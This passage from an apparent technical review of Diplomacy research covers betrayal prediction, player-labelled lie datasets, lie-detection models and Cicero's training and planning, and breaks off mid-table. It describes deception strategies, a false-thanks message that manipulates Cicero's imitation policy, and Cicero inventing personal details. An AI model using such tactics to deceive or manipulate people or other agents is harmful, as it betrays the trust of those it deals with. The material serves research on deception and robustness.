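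The board position could also explain both the tone of the messages and the attack. Suppose France and Germany have just eliminated England. France has nine supply centres and Germany has five, with hardly any units guarding the French border. France writes cheerfully because the game is going well. Germany writes politely and makes many requests because it depends on French help. Two seasons later, France attacks because Germany is an easy target. The messages would predict the attack without having caused it, and France might have written just as cheerfully while it was still undecided about attacking.

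Matching rules out only some explanations of this kind. It accounts for the possibility that betrayals happen late in the game, when everyone writes differently, or that old friends write more warmly than new ones. It doesn't control for centre counts, shared borders, undefended centres or the players' skill. Niculae and colleagues left map positions out of their classifier because they were interested in language.

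The second classifier provides slightly stronger evidence because it compares earlier and later seasons of friendships that all ended in betrayal. A betrayer who is simply cheerful would be cheerful throughout, so personality alone can't explain a late change. But the board also changes from season to season, and that could explain it.

A better test would match pairs on their number of centres and on what each could capture from the other, then check whether tone still predicted an attack. The public data from Niculae and colleagues allow only a small part of this, because they don't include centre counts or unit positions. They do include the two countries, the year and each season's acts of support or attack, so one could check whether certain pairs of neighbours are more common among the betrayals.

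Even a cue that passed this test might stop working once players knew about it. *It Takes Two to Negotiate* notes that people can use linguistic cues strategically to deceive, and a player who had read about the planning words could easily add a few. Betrayal in the moves also differs from lying in the messages. A player can attack an ally without having promised anything, and identifying the lies requires the players' own labels.

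### Message frequency and player rating

The top 5% of players in the WebDiplomacy corpus sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average, but it is just as hard to tell cause from effect here. Bakhtin and colleagues believe that less experienced players are missing chances to coordinate, and this may well be true.

But the figure doesn't prove that talking more wins games. Someone who spends an hour on each turn will probably write more messages and also choose better orders. Players in strong positions have more units to coordinate, and others have more reason to write to them and expect a reply than to write to a player with one surviving army, who has little to offer. Skilled players may also prefer games where everybody talks a lot.

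Simulations give some idea of how misleading the link can be. Bakhtin and colleagues changed Cicero's timing rules so that it sent about four times as many messages. Against six agents that imitated human players, its average score rose from 32.0% to 50.4%. Against six copies of the ordinary Cicero, which plans its moves as well as imitating people, it rose only from 14.3% to 15.7%, with an uncertainty of 1.2 points.

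According to the researchers, friendly messages and friendly moves go together in the human records, so the imitation agents had learned to respond to many friendly messages with friendly moves. This made them easy to exploit. The content of the messages hardly seemed to matter. Cicero did at least as well against the imitators when the team removed the filters that blocked nonsense, since it could then send more messages.

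Neither kind of opponent is human, so we can't infer from these results how much extra talking would help in a human game. Researchers could measure this by asking players to write more in randomly chosen games and comparing their scores in those games with their scores in the rest.

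## Identifying lies and misplaced trust in the messages

As the Vienna example showed, a game's log records whether a player kept a promise, but not whether the promise was false when the player made it. Austria thanked Germany warmly just before invading it. Niculae and colleagues took this to mean that Austria had concealed its intention, but Austria may have changed its mind after sending the message. To identify lies, researchers need to know what the sender was thinking, and the simplest way to find out is to ask during the game.

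### Four ways to let down an ally

In these invented examples, Austria wants to move from Vienna to Bohemia and hopes for help from Italy's army in Tyrolia.

| Kind | Italy's message | What Italy knew or intended | Italy's order to Tyrolia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "I'll support Vienna into Bohemia." | It had already decided to attack Vienna | Move to Vienna |
| Changed plan | "You can count on Tyrolia this turn." | It meant this, then heard that France was coming for Venice | Move to Venice |
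| Omission | "I won't attack Vienna this spring." | This was true, but it had agreed to help Germany into Bohemia | Support Munich to Bohemia |
| Honest mistake | "The support for Vienna is in." | It believed this, but had picked the wrong destination | Support Vienna to Trieste |

A program that compares promises with orders would flag the lie, the changed plan and the mistake. It would miss the omission, because Italy did what it said. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) calls a mismatch between a promised and an actual order a broken commitment, and notes that it may be an honest mistake. It adds that a player who apologises for typing the wrong order may be lying about the error.

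Changed plans are the hardest to classify. Italy's message was honest when it was sent, but if Italy changes its plan and says nothing, Austria will go on relying on the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this silence as deception because it affects what Austria believes and does. Under a narrower definition, Italy lies only if Austria asks, "Still on for Bohemia?" and Italy says yes.

### Asking the players

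For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues recruited top-ranked players, community leaders and tournament veterans, along with less experienced people who were committed to finishing a game. The average player had played more than fifty games and claimed to be a better liar than most. Because a game could last a month, they paid each player at least $40 for finishing. They also offered $24 for winning, which players could split in a draw, and $10 for telling the most successful lies. They kept the lying bonus small so that nobody would mark every message as a lie. No player marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies.

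The players wrote to each other through a bot on the chat service Discord. The bot held back each message until the sender had marked it as true or as a lie, and the recipient then marked whether they believed it. The researchers told players that lying typically means saying something you know to be false in order to deceive. They also told players to mark a message as a lie if it mixed truth and lies.

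This definition fits the first row of the table but not the omission. Peskov and colleagues count strategic omissions as deception, but a player in Italy's position has said nothing false and could reasonably mark the message as true.

The labels can separate messages that would look alike in an ordinary log. In the sample conversation from *Diplomacy*, Russia agrees with Turkey to keep the Black Sea empty and marks the agreement as a lie. Two game years later, Russia apologises for missing Turkey's request to withdraw its fleet from there and marks the apology as true. Without the labels, a reader would probably take the apology for another excuse.

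The lie labels also contain some noise. In one game, Germany explained its silence by joking that it had been brewing lagers. Italy marked this as a lie, but told Germany that it didn't think the joke was meant to deceive.

In the nine games the researchers used to train their models, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages (4.5%) as lies. Recipients suspected almost the same number, 566, but these were mostly different messages. The researchers named the four combinations of what the sender meant and what the recipient believed, and the table shows how often each occurred among 2,475 messages from two games kept for testing. The paper gives the two counts for lies, and the two for truthful messages follow from its figure for the players' overall accuracy.

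| | Recipient believed the message | Recipient suspected a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sender meant it | Straightforward: about 2,143 | Cassandra: about 125 |
| Sender was lying | Deceived: 165 | Caught: 42 |

Recipients caught only 42 of 207 lies, or 20%. In one exchange, as their alliance fell apart, Italy told Germany that a liar would just smile and agree, whereas Italy was being honest because it had sincerely thought of them as partners. Germany believed the message, which Italy had marked as a lie.

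### Why accuracy misleads

Players in the study by Peskov and colleagues correctly judged 88.3% of all messages, true and false. Peskov and colleagues mistakenly describe this as the share of lies that people spot. The figure is high because most messages are true and players believe most messages.

Suppose there are 1,000 messages, of which 45 are lies. A reader who believes everything will be right 955 times, for an accuracy of 95.5%, without catching a single lie. A more suspicious reader flags 60 messages, and 20 of them are lies. This reader raises 40 false alarms and misses 25 lies, so accuracy falls to 93.5%. To see that the second reader is more useful, we need the two quantities in the F1 score, precision ($P$) and recall ($R$):

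$$\text{precision} = \frac{20}{60} \approx 33\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{20}{45} \approx 44\%$$

The real players identified lies with a precision of about 25% and a recall of 20%. They would have been more accurate if they had never suspected a lie, since 91.6% of the test messages were true. But they caught about three times as many lies as the 14 or so they would have caught by distributing their roughly 167 suspicions at random.

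The best model detected lies about as well as the players did. It was a neural network that read the conversation up to each message and also received the difference between the two players' centre counts. It caught 38 lies, and its F1 score for lies was 27.0, compared with 22.5 for the players. On macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for lies and for truths, the model scored 57.2, the players 58.1, and a model that always answers "truth" 47.8.

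The model and the players tended to catch different lies. They both caught only ten lies, and both missed 137. According to Peskov and colleagues, players were better at catching lies that they could check by asking someone else, which the model couldn't do because it had access to only one conversation. The model was better at catching lies that involved promises of long alliances, lengthy apologies, or stories that blamed another country. A player who used the model as an adviser might therefore catch more lies than either would alone, but following both sets of suspicions would also lead to more false alarms.

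The researchers say that both do well when liars get specific, since half of the lies that both caught contain the word "support". That is only about five messages, too few to establish a pattern. A simpler model based only on individual words associated "sincerely" and "frankly" with lies, and "dude" and "man" with truth.

### Treating honest messages as unlabelled

Players may not admit to all their lies. Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *PU-Lie*, therefore trust only the labels on messages that senders marked as lies, and treat the rest as a mixture of truths and undiscovered lies. This is called positive-unlabelled learning. In its standard form, the model tries to minimise

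$$R = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{lies}}[\ell(x, \text{lie})] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[\ell(x, \text{truth})] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{lies}}[\ell(x, \text{truth})]$$

where $\ell(x, \text{lie})$ is the penalty for failing to call message $x$ a lie, $\ell(x, \text{truth})$ is the penalty for failing to call it true, and $\pi$ is the assumed share of lies, here 5%. The middle term penalises the model whenever it suspects an unlabelled message. Since some of those suspicions should be correct, the last term subtracts the penalty that the hidden lies are expected to add.

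PU-Lie takes a numerical summary of each message from BERT, an existing language model that it leaves unchanged, and adds simple features such as pronouns, hedging, sentiment, the season and the players' scores. Only 1,345 parameters need training, and the whole process takes under two minutes. The model reached a macro F1 of 0.60.

Kuwar and colleagues compare this with 0.49 for a larger model that also used BERT and the balance of power. But Peskov and colleagues reported 0.56 for a similar model and 0.57 for their best one, so the improvement over the published results is much smaller. Kuwar and colleagues also don't report precision or recall for lies, which a player would need to know before relying on the warnings.

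A more basic problem is that PU-Lie treats messages as unlabelled when their senders marked them as true. The paper also describes the labels the wrong way round, with "true" meaning a lie. Distrusting the senders' labels makes sense if players hid many lies, but the researchers score the model against those same labels, so a hidden lie that it correctly finds counts as a false alarm. The 5% is also an assumption, close to the rate players reported, so PU-Lie doesn't measure how many lies they left out.

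### Asking whether an offer is too good to be true

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, look at what each side stands to gain from a proposal. Their program, CTRL-D, translates a message into the orders that the sender wants from the recipient and the orders that the sender promises in return. It then uses Cicero's value function to calculate three quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}
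\text{bait} &= u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat a_j)\\
\text{switch} &= u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j)\\
\text{edge} &= u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $i$ is the recipient, $j$ is the sender, and $u$ is a player's estimated future score. The proposed actions are $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a_j$, while $a_i$ is what the recipient would otherwise do and $a_j$ is what the sender might do instead of keeping the promise. Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer. Switch is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks the promise, and edge is what a cheating sender gains if the recipient accepts.

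Suppose Italy offers to support Austria's move from Vienna to Bohemia but could attack Vienna instead. With invented estimates, Austria expects 20% if it moves and Italy helps, 17% if it stays home and Italy orders the support anyway, and 9% if it moves and Italy takes Vienna. The bait is Austria's gain from moving if Italy helps, which is 3 points. The switch is Austria's loss if it moves and Italy attacks instead of helping, which is 11 points. Italy's attack is worth 22% to Italy if Austria has left Vienna and 16% if it hasn't, so Italy's edge from Austria's move is 6 points. Austria should be careful, because it could lose more by trusting Italy than it could gain, and Italy benefits more from attacking if Austria moves.

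An honest Italy could make the same offer, with the same three values. These values measure the opportunity to cheat, and most useful deals in Diplomacy give someone that opportunity. CTRL-D therefore passes them, with BERT's summary of the text, to a classifier trained on the players' labels.

The researchers tested their lie-detection method on 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, 80 of which were lies. They compared it with Peskov's best model and with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. In one version, they asked Llama whether each message was deceptive. In another, Llama compared each message with the orders Cicero predicted the sender would give.

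| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected translations | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Peskov's best model | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Llama, asked directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, comparing orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages as lies and was right about 19. In its one false alarm, Germany could have profited by betraying Russia but kept its promise. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal the program could translate into orders. The researchers say they want high recall, so that warnings make players stop and think, but their method has high precision and low recall.

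The precision of 0.950 is based on only 20 flagged messages, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.99. The training and test messages also came from the same 12 games, so the classifier may have recognised particular liars.

Llama flagged 45.5% of all messages when asked directly, with precision barely above the 8% that random flagging would achieve. But it is a small model from 2024, so this result doesn't show that today's language models would do as badly.

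In a further test, the researchers ran CTRL-D on the games from Meta's archive, which have no lie labels. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of these as deceptive. The reviewers decided by comparing the sender's promises with the orders, so they may have counted changed plans and mistakes as lies. (The Cicero team faced the same lack of labels when it tried to score messages for likely lies.)

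### What a low rate of lying shows

Across all 12 games, *Should I Trust You?* counts 842 lies in 17,289 messages, or 4.9%. It classifies only 286 of them as lies about moves, which is less than 1.7% of all messages. This count is rough because the researchers sorted the lies by keywords such as "support", "move" and "hold", so a false "Deal." in reply to a proposed move would end up under "other". The categories also add up to 824, not 842, so there is a small error somewhere.

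The low percentage of lies still amounts to about ten per player per game, or three or four between each pair of players, and one may be enough for a betrayal. Many messages also give no opportunity to lie about a move. Annotators marked up 8,878 pieces of text, mostly from these games, for the 2024 paper by Wongkamjan and colleagues, and found no planned move in about half of them. If the same is true of whole messages, lies about moves make up roughly 3.3% of the messages in which such a lie was possible.

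One explanation for the low rate is that players need to be trusted. Anyone who lies all the time will soon have no allies, and experienced players may meet again in later games. Some support comes from 24 games between people and Cicero, in which Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked players to label lies. Across the games, the two to four people in each marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies. Of these, 273 went to Cicero, about 5.3% of the messages people sent it, and 45 went to other people, about 2.0% of the messages people sent each other. The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge. The few people in each game may also have sided with each other against a stronger opponent.

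Players may also save their lies for decisive moments. In the game that Peskov and colleagues describe in most detail, Italy had become too strong, and the four other survivors allied against it. Italy told each of them it would accept a five-way draw. They believed it despite its record, and Italy then attacked and eliminated Austria. More lies occurred in that game year than in any other. The researchers also found that messages about contested regions such as Budapest and Sevastopol were more likely to be lies than messages about safer ones such as Berlin.

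If lies are concentrated in this way, the average rate is a poor guide to whether a particular promise can be trusted. In the earlier Vienna example, Austria did better by moving if the chance of Italian support was above 40%. Even if 95% of Italy's messages are honest, the chance of support could be below 40% on the turn when Italy can take Vienna, because that is when it has most reason to lie.

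The third possibility is that players didn't report all their lies. Peskov and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to call their own statements lies and would prefer to choose between degrees of deception. Players in an average game had to label over 1,400 messages between them, and some may have clicked "truth" without thinking. Being studied may also have made them lie less, in which case the labels would be correct but the play would be unusual. The $10 bonus encouraged players to mark their lies, but it may not have outweighed these effects.

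The games with Cicero don't show how many lies players left unmarked. The overall rate of marked lies was only 4.3%, even though the definition of a lie was broader in these games and included hedging about alliances. But players could also mark a message as neutral, and they had just ten minutes per turn, either of which could have lowered the rate. Players were very bad at detecting each other's lies. They suspected 162 messages from other people and caught five of the 45 lies, while choosing 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

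Lying at decisive moments seems the most plausible explanation, because it fits both the low average and the success of individual betrayals, but most of the evidence for it comes from one striking game. Twelve games are too few to settle the question, because messages within a game aren't independent, some people played more than once, and the rate of lying varied from 4.5% in the nine training games to 8.4% in the test messages.

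Researchers could match the labels to the orders and check whether lies become more common just before an attack. Peskov and colleagues also asked players after each game whom they had betrayed. If players often named someone they had never marked a lie to, that would suggest they under-reported their lies, though some may have attacked without ever promising not to.

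## Training a model to imitate the players' orders and messages

Cicero's designers trained one model on the WebDiplomacy corpus to predict a player's next message and others to predict players' orders. They wanted the agent's messages to match its moves, but the records don't contain the players' plans, so they also needed a substitute for those plans.

### Predicting the next message

Bakhtin and colleagues started with R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that had already learned general English from internet text. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on the corpus. For each message in the training games, the model received a written description of the situation in which the player wrote it:

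- the player's conversations with all six opponents up to that moment
- the position on the board and the recent orders
- the settings of the game, the season and the time since the last message
- the player's rating band
- the intent, meaning the planned actions of the sender and the recipient

In a sample input from Brown and colleagues, Turkey is about to write to Austria in fall 1902. In the intent, Turkey's fleet moves from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea with support from Austria's fleet in Greece. The message the model is trained to predict begins, "i want you to support me into the ION".

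The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If $x$ is the description of the situation, $z$ is the intent, and $y$ is the message the person actually sent, training tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, z, y_{<k})$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the message, $y_{<k}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The lower the probability the model gives a token, the more that token adds to the total. A token given a probability of 50% adds about 0.7, and one given 1% adds about 4.6. The total does not depend on whether the message was true or helped the player win. The best possible model under this objective would write exactly as the players did, including their mistakes.

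The team gave the model each player's rating band during training and set the band to 5 during play. Training only on the best players would have excluded about four fifths of the accounts, whose messages also teach a model how to talk about Diplomacy. The setting can only reproduce differences between bands that exist in the records, and it doesn't separate a strong player's good messages from the careless ones.

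The first message of a game was a particular problem because there was no conversation to continue and the style varied a lot. Brown and colleagues therefore inserted two messages written by Diplomacy experts into the history, as if the agent had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, people preferred the one generated with the experts' examples 73% of the time.

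### Adding intents to messages that had none

An agent that only imitates messages might promise a support order it does not plan to give. Cicero's developers therefore wanted to choose its moves first and have the model write messages to fit them. To learn this, the model needed examples of messages paired with plans, but the corpus has only messages and final orders.

Using the final orders as the plans would have caused two problems. Suppose Italy writes, "I'll support Vienna into Bohemia," and then attacks Vienna. If Italy was lying, the model would learn that a player who plans to attack Vienna offers to support it. If Italy meant the promise but changed its mind after hearing from France, the model would learn the same wrong lesson.

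Bakhtin and colleagues instead define a message's intent as the actions its sender and recipient would most likely take, on the current turn and shortly afterwards, if they exchanged no more messages. To estimate these actions, they trained an "intent model" to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation. They built it from a smaller language model, BART, which they had first fine-tuned to write Diplomacy messages.

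They wanted the intent model to learn mostly from turns in which players did what they said. Since nobody had labelled the lies, they used complaints as evidence. If Italy has just broken a promise, Austria is more likely to begin the next turn with something like "you lied to me last turn". An early version of the dialogue model could estimate how likely such a message was, whether or not Austria actually sent one. The lie score of a turn is

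$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

where $M$ is a list of complaints, $D_t$ is the conversation during turn $t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation at the start of the next turn. $P_{i \to j}(m)$ is the probability that player $i$ sends complaint $m$ to player $j$. The score adds up the probabilities of the complaints for each pair of players and takes the highest total. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

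A high score means that someone has reason to feel cheated, which isn't quite the same as a lie. An honest change of plan would also raise it. So might a strategic omission, in which nothing the player said was false. For this purpose the difference hardly matters, because the aim was to remove turns in which words and orders didn't match. (The 5% is a cut-off that the team chose, so it's no estimate of how often players lied.)

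The trained intent model then labeled every message in the corpus with an intent, including those from the turns removed earlier. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England has a fleet in the North Sea and France has an army in Belgium. England asks whether France wants the fleet to support Belgium. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move.

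To find the intent of England's question, the team cut off the conversation just after it, so the model couldn't see France's answer. They inserted two mock messages in which each player told the other, "I've entered those orders." This made the model predict what would happen if both sides accepted the proposal. The recorded intent is that Belgium holds and the fleet supports it, even though France rejected this in its answer. For England's second message, the recorded intent is that the fleet supports the move to Holland.

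The team hand-labelled 194 messages with the orders they mentioned and checked how often the predicted actions contained those orders.

| Intent model | Predictions that contained the labelled orders |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Fine-tuned on Diplomacy messages first | 87% |
| With mock agreement as well | 93% |
| With high-scoring turns removed as well | 97% |

The last step improved the result by only about eight messages, so the benefit of the lie score is less certain than the benefit of the whole procedure. The test also checked only the orders that a message mentioned. An intent includes orders for all of both players' units, so the model's guesses about the other orders were not tested.

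It would be hard to do without such guesses, because players often leave out details of their moves. Annotators for Wongkamjan and colleagues marked up 8,878 pieces of text, and only 598 gave complete information about a move. Another 3,306 left out details such as the location of a unit, and in 562 the player agreed to something without naming it. A reader can usually work out what "I will support you there" means from the board and the earlier messages, both of which the intent model had.

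The intents don't show what the players were secretly planning. If Italy falsely promises to support Vienna, the procedure should label the message with an intent in which Italy gives that support. The dialogue model then learns to write this promise when the plan is to keep it, so many of the players' lies in effect become examples of honest messages. This is a sensible way to train an agent, but it means researchers can't use Cicero's intents to study how people deceive each other.

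### How much the board and the intents helped

During play, the intents came from Cicero's planning system, and changing them changed the messages. In one position, Cicero, playing England, asked France for support when the intent was to land an army in Belgium, but offered France support when the intent was to land in Norway and help France take Belgium.

To measure the effect, two expert players rated messages from three versions of the model in 126 situations. They noted whether each message fitted the position and the agent's plan, and whether it was notably better than what an average person would write.

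| Version of the model | Fits the position | Fits the plan | Notably good | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| With the board and other game information | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| With intents as well | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts messages from real games, and a lower value means better predictions. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

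The board mainly reduced the model's mistakes about the position, while the intents mainly helped it stick to the plan. With intents, 12 more of the 126 messages fitted the plan and ten more were notably good. Only four more fitted the position, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts didn't know which version had written each message, but they were authors of the paper. They had also picked the situations because they found them interesting, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary turns.

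The improvement in perplexity from intents is weaker evidence than it appears, because the intent model read each message before labelling it, so the intent contained information about the message the dialogue model had to predict. The improvement shows that the dialogue model used this information, but not that it would write better messages when the plan came from somewhere else. The experts' ratings are more useful for judging that.

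People who have watched Cicero over whole games have been less impressed. USC Viterbi quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers behind the 24 games between Cicero and people, as saying, "What it's saying is things a Diplomacy player has said before." He also thought the messages didn't reflect what Cicero was doing. The 92.9% comes from ratings of single messages in selected positions, which may be why it is hard to reconcile with these judgements. Even if each message fits the plan, the messages together can make a poor conversation, especially if the plan keeps changing.

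### Copying habits that don't suit an agent

The model imitated the players' talk about earlier games and their personal lives, but Cicero's versions were made up. A filter that searched for a list of phrases blocked 10 (0.8%) of 1,330 unfiltered messages generated for positions in Cicero's first 15 league games. This suggests that such inventions were fairly uncommon, although the filter would miss any that used other words.

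The model also imitated Cicero's own earlier messages, since they were part of the conversation. After a few short, dull ones, it tended to continue in the same style. The team blocked messages of fewer than 20 characters if they came first in a conversation that turn or followed another short one. This rule caught 10% of the 1,330 messages, far more than the filter for invented details. Another 3.8% were exact repeats of something Cicero had already sent that turn.

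The separate model that decided when to send messages sent too few, partly because it imitated how often ordinary players write. It also had no access to Cicero's intents, so it might not send a message when a plan depended on another player's help.

Brown and colleagues added two rules. In the first two game years, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tried to write to any player with whom it planned to exchange support, arrange a convoy or attack a common enemy. The team didn't trust the imitation model to bring up these plans. The second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of the later turns, but it accounted for less than 16% of the messages sent in those turns.

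### Catching nonsense with corrupted messages

The dialogue model often contradicted itself or discussed impossible moves, even with the board and the intent as input. The team therefore checked each message and had the model try again if the message failed. To train the checkers, the team needed many examples of bad messages, which they made by corrupting human-written ones.

The simplest method was to swap names, turning "Move to Paris this turn" into "Move to Picardy this turn". Another was to delete one to three earlier messages from the conversation, so that a good reply seemed unrelated to what came before it. The most productive method hid half the words in a message and had a language model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation. The results read well but were often wrong, like a language model's natural mistakes.

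The team made extra examples for things the dialogue model did badly. It often miscounted units or territories by one or two, so they had a model fill in the gaps in messages that contained numbers. They did the same with words such as "can't" and "won't". For explanations, they had a weak model finish a human-written sentence after a word like "because".

Cicero's developers then trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from corrupted ones. The classifiers differed in the kind of corruption they were trained to detect and in how much of the conversation and board they received as input. If any classifier assigned a message too high a probability of being nonsense, Cicero didn't send it.

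Diplomacy experts labelled messages from 11 development games to help set the thresholds. They judged 348 of the 1,448 messages used for this to be nonsensical. The final settings caught 90.2% of the nonsensical messages and rejected 63.2% of all messages.

| | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 314 | 34 |
| Sensible | 601 | 499 |

The filter rejected more than half of the sensible messages, but it reduced the share of nonsense from 24% to about 6%. This was worthwhile because rejecting a message only meant taking the time to write another. At this rate, the model needed an average of 2.72 attempts to get a message through. The classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in 362 other messages from the same games. This is a fairer estimate because the team hadn't used those messages to set the thresholds. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 53% of the model's messages.

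Brown and colleagues checked whether a filter this strict let through only bland replies such as "ok", and found that it shortened the median message by 7.3%. Among messages of at least 30 characters, the median fell by only 1.7%, so the filter doesn't seem to have removed detailed proposals just for being long.

Contradictions between messages could still get past it. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero was playing Austria and asked whether Italy could move one army out of Venice and another into it. Italy said that this was the plan. Cicero later wrote that it didn't like the move to Venice, and Italy replied, "You suggested I move to Venice!" Each of Cicero's messages would have been reasonable on its own.

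The method is also limited because it treats everything people wrote as sensible. If players often made a particular mistake about the map, the classifiers would learn to accept it. The classifiers were not trained to judge whether a message was honest or wise, so the team used other filters to compare messages with Cicero's intent and estimate how they would affect its score.

### Imitating successful negotiators

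Newer language models write more fluently than R2C2, but they may not negotiate as people do. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters with human players. For 1,000 negotiations from webDiplomacy games, each model wrote a reply to the other player's last message. Another language model then checked the replies for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring, and expressing personal thoughts.

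For each model, they calculated how often each tactic appeared per sentence and averaged the results over all the negotiations. This gave a list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{m}$, which they compared with the corresponding list for people, $\mathbf{h}$. One of their measures was the ordinary distance between the two:

$$d = \lVert \mathbf{m} - \mathbf{h} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{8} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

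Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 pieces of human dialogue, selected from periods in which the number of supply centres rose. Cicero's team had instead used the rating band to ask for a good player's style. Fine-tuning made all three models write more like people, particularly in their use of rapport, compliments and apologies, but they still differed from people in their use of reassurance and personal thoughts.

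Part of the remaining gap may come from the measurement, since personal thoughts were also the tactic on which the checking model agreed least with human experts. The distance also ignores timing, so a model that apologised as often as people do, but always at the wrong moment, would get a perfect score for apologies. The models didn't play full games, so we don't know whether fine-tuning made them better or worse at Diplomacy.

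A model trained on dialogue selected by success may learn how people write when they are already winning, which won't necessarily help it win. In the human games, all eight tactics correlated positively with gaining centres, and discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. But players who wrote more used more of every tactic, and a strong position may explain both the writing and the success, as with message frequency and rating.

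### Thanking England for a promise it never made

The same confusion of cause and correlation affects models that predict orders, where it makes an agent easy to manipulate. In an example from Brown and colleagues, England can carry an army by sea to either Norway or Belgium, and Russia would much prefer Belgium. Their imitation policy, which takes the messages as well as the board as input, gave a probability of about 94% to Norway, the natural continuation of England's opening.

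The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to move to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The imitation policy now gave that move a probability of 85%.

They suggest that players seldom send such thanks unless there really is an agreement. The agreement causes both the thanks and the move to Belgium, so in the records the two occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the corpus has 1,000 positions like this one. In 50 of them England has agreed to go to Belgium, and it does so 90% of the time. In the other 950 it goes there 5% of the time. Russia sends thanks in 20 of the 50 cases with an agreement and, through some misunderstanding, in one of the cases without. Among the 21 positions with thanks, the expected share of moves to Belgium is

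$$P(\text{Belgium} \mid \text{thanks}) = \frac{20 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.05}{21} \approx 86\%$$

This is the right answer for someone reading old games. But when Russia invents the agreement, the false thanks give England no new reason to go to Belgium, so the probability of that move should stay near 5%.

The policy could have checked the earlier conversation and found no agreement, but training would have done little to teach it this. Players in the records so rarely give thanks for an agreement that was never made that checking would hardly have improved the policy's predictions. Training may even have taught it not to rely on such a check, because the input was limited to 2,048 tokens and, in a long game, could include the thanks but not the earlier agreement.

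More games of the same kind probably wouldn't solve the problem. People rarely try this trick on each other, because most players know what they have agreed to and wouldn't fall for it. The policy predicts human moves well when the other players behave like those in the corpus, but it can stop playing like a human as soon as one of them deliberately does something unusual. Brown and colleagues give only this one position and don't report how often the trick works. But in the simulated games, imitation agents gave way to anyone who sent them enough friendly messages, which suggests that the weakness is general.

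The nonsense filters don't help here because they check only the messages Cicero writes. To resist Russia's message, an agent has to consider whether going to Belgium would be good for England. Cicero does this by planning.

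## Planning that is held close to human play

Russia's false thanks could fool a policy that only imitates people. A planner that only looked for the highest score would resist the trick, but it would also predict that people would play as it does. Cicero's planning method, piKL, is a compromise that models each player as seeking a high score, with a penalty for departing from what people usually do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues developed it for no-press Diplomacy in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), and the Cicero team adapted it to games with messages.

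### Score minus distance

The penalty depends on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $\pi$ is the policy a player might adopt and $\tau$ is the imitation policy, now serving as the anchor policy, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

For each action, the formula compares how often the player would choose it with how often the anchor would, and averages the result over the player's choices. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If a player always chose one action that the anchor would choose 5% of the time, the divergence would be ln 20, or about 3.

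In piKL, each player $i$ maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score against the other players' policies and $\lambda$ is the anchor strength. If the others' play is fixed and $Q(a)$ is the expected score of action $a$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of this known result. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\lambda \ln Z - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the player does best by making it zero, which means playing $\pi^*$.

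Suppose a player has three possible actions, which people choose 70%, 25% and 5% of the time and which have expected scores of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.20. The action with the highest expected score is then the one people choose least often.

| Anchor strength | First action | Second action | Third action | Expected score | Distance from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor policy alone | 70% | 25% | 5% | 11.5% | 0 |
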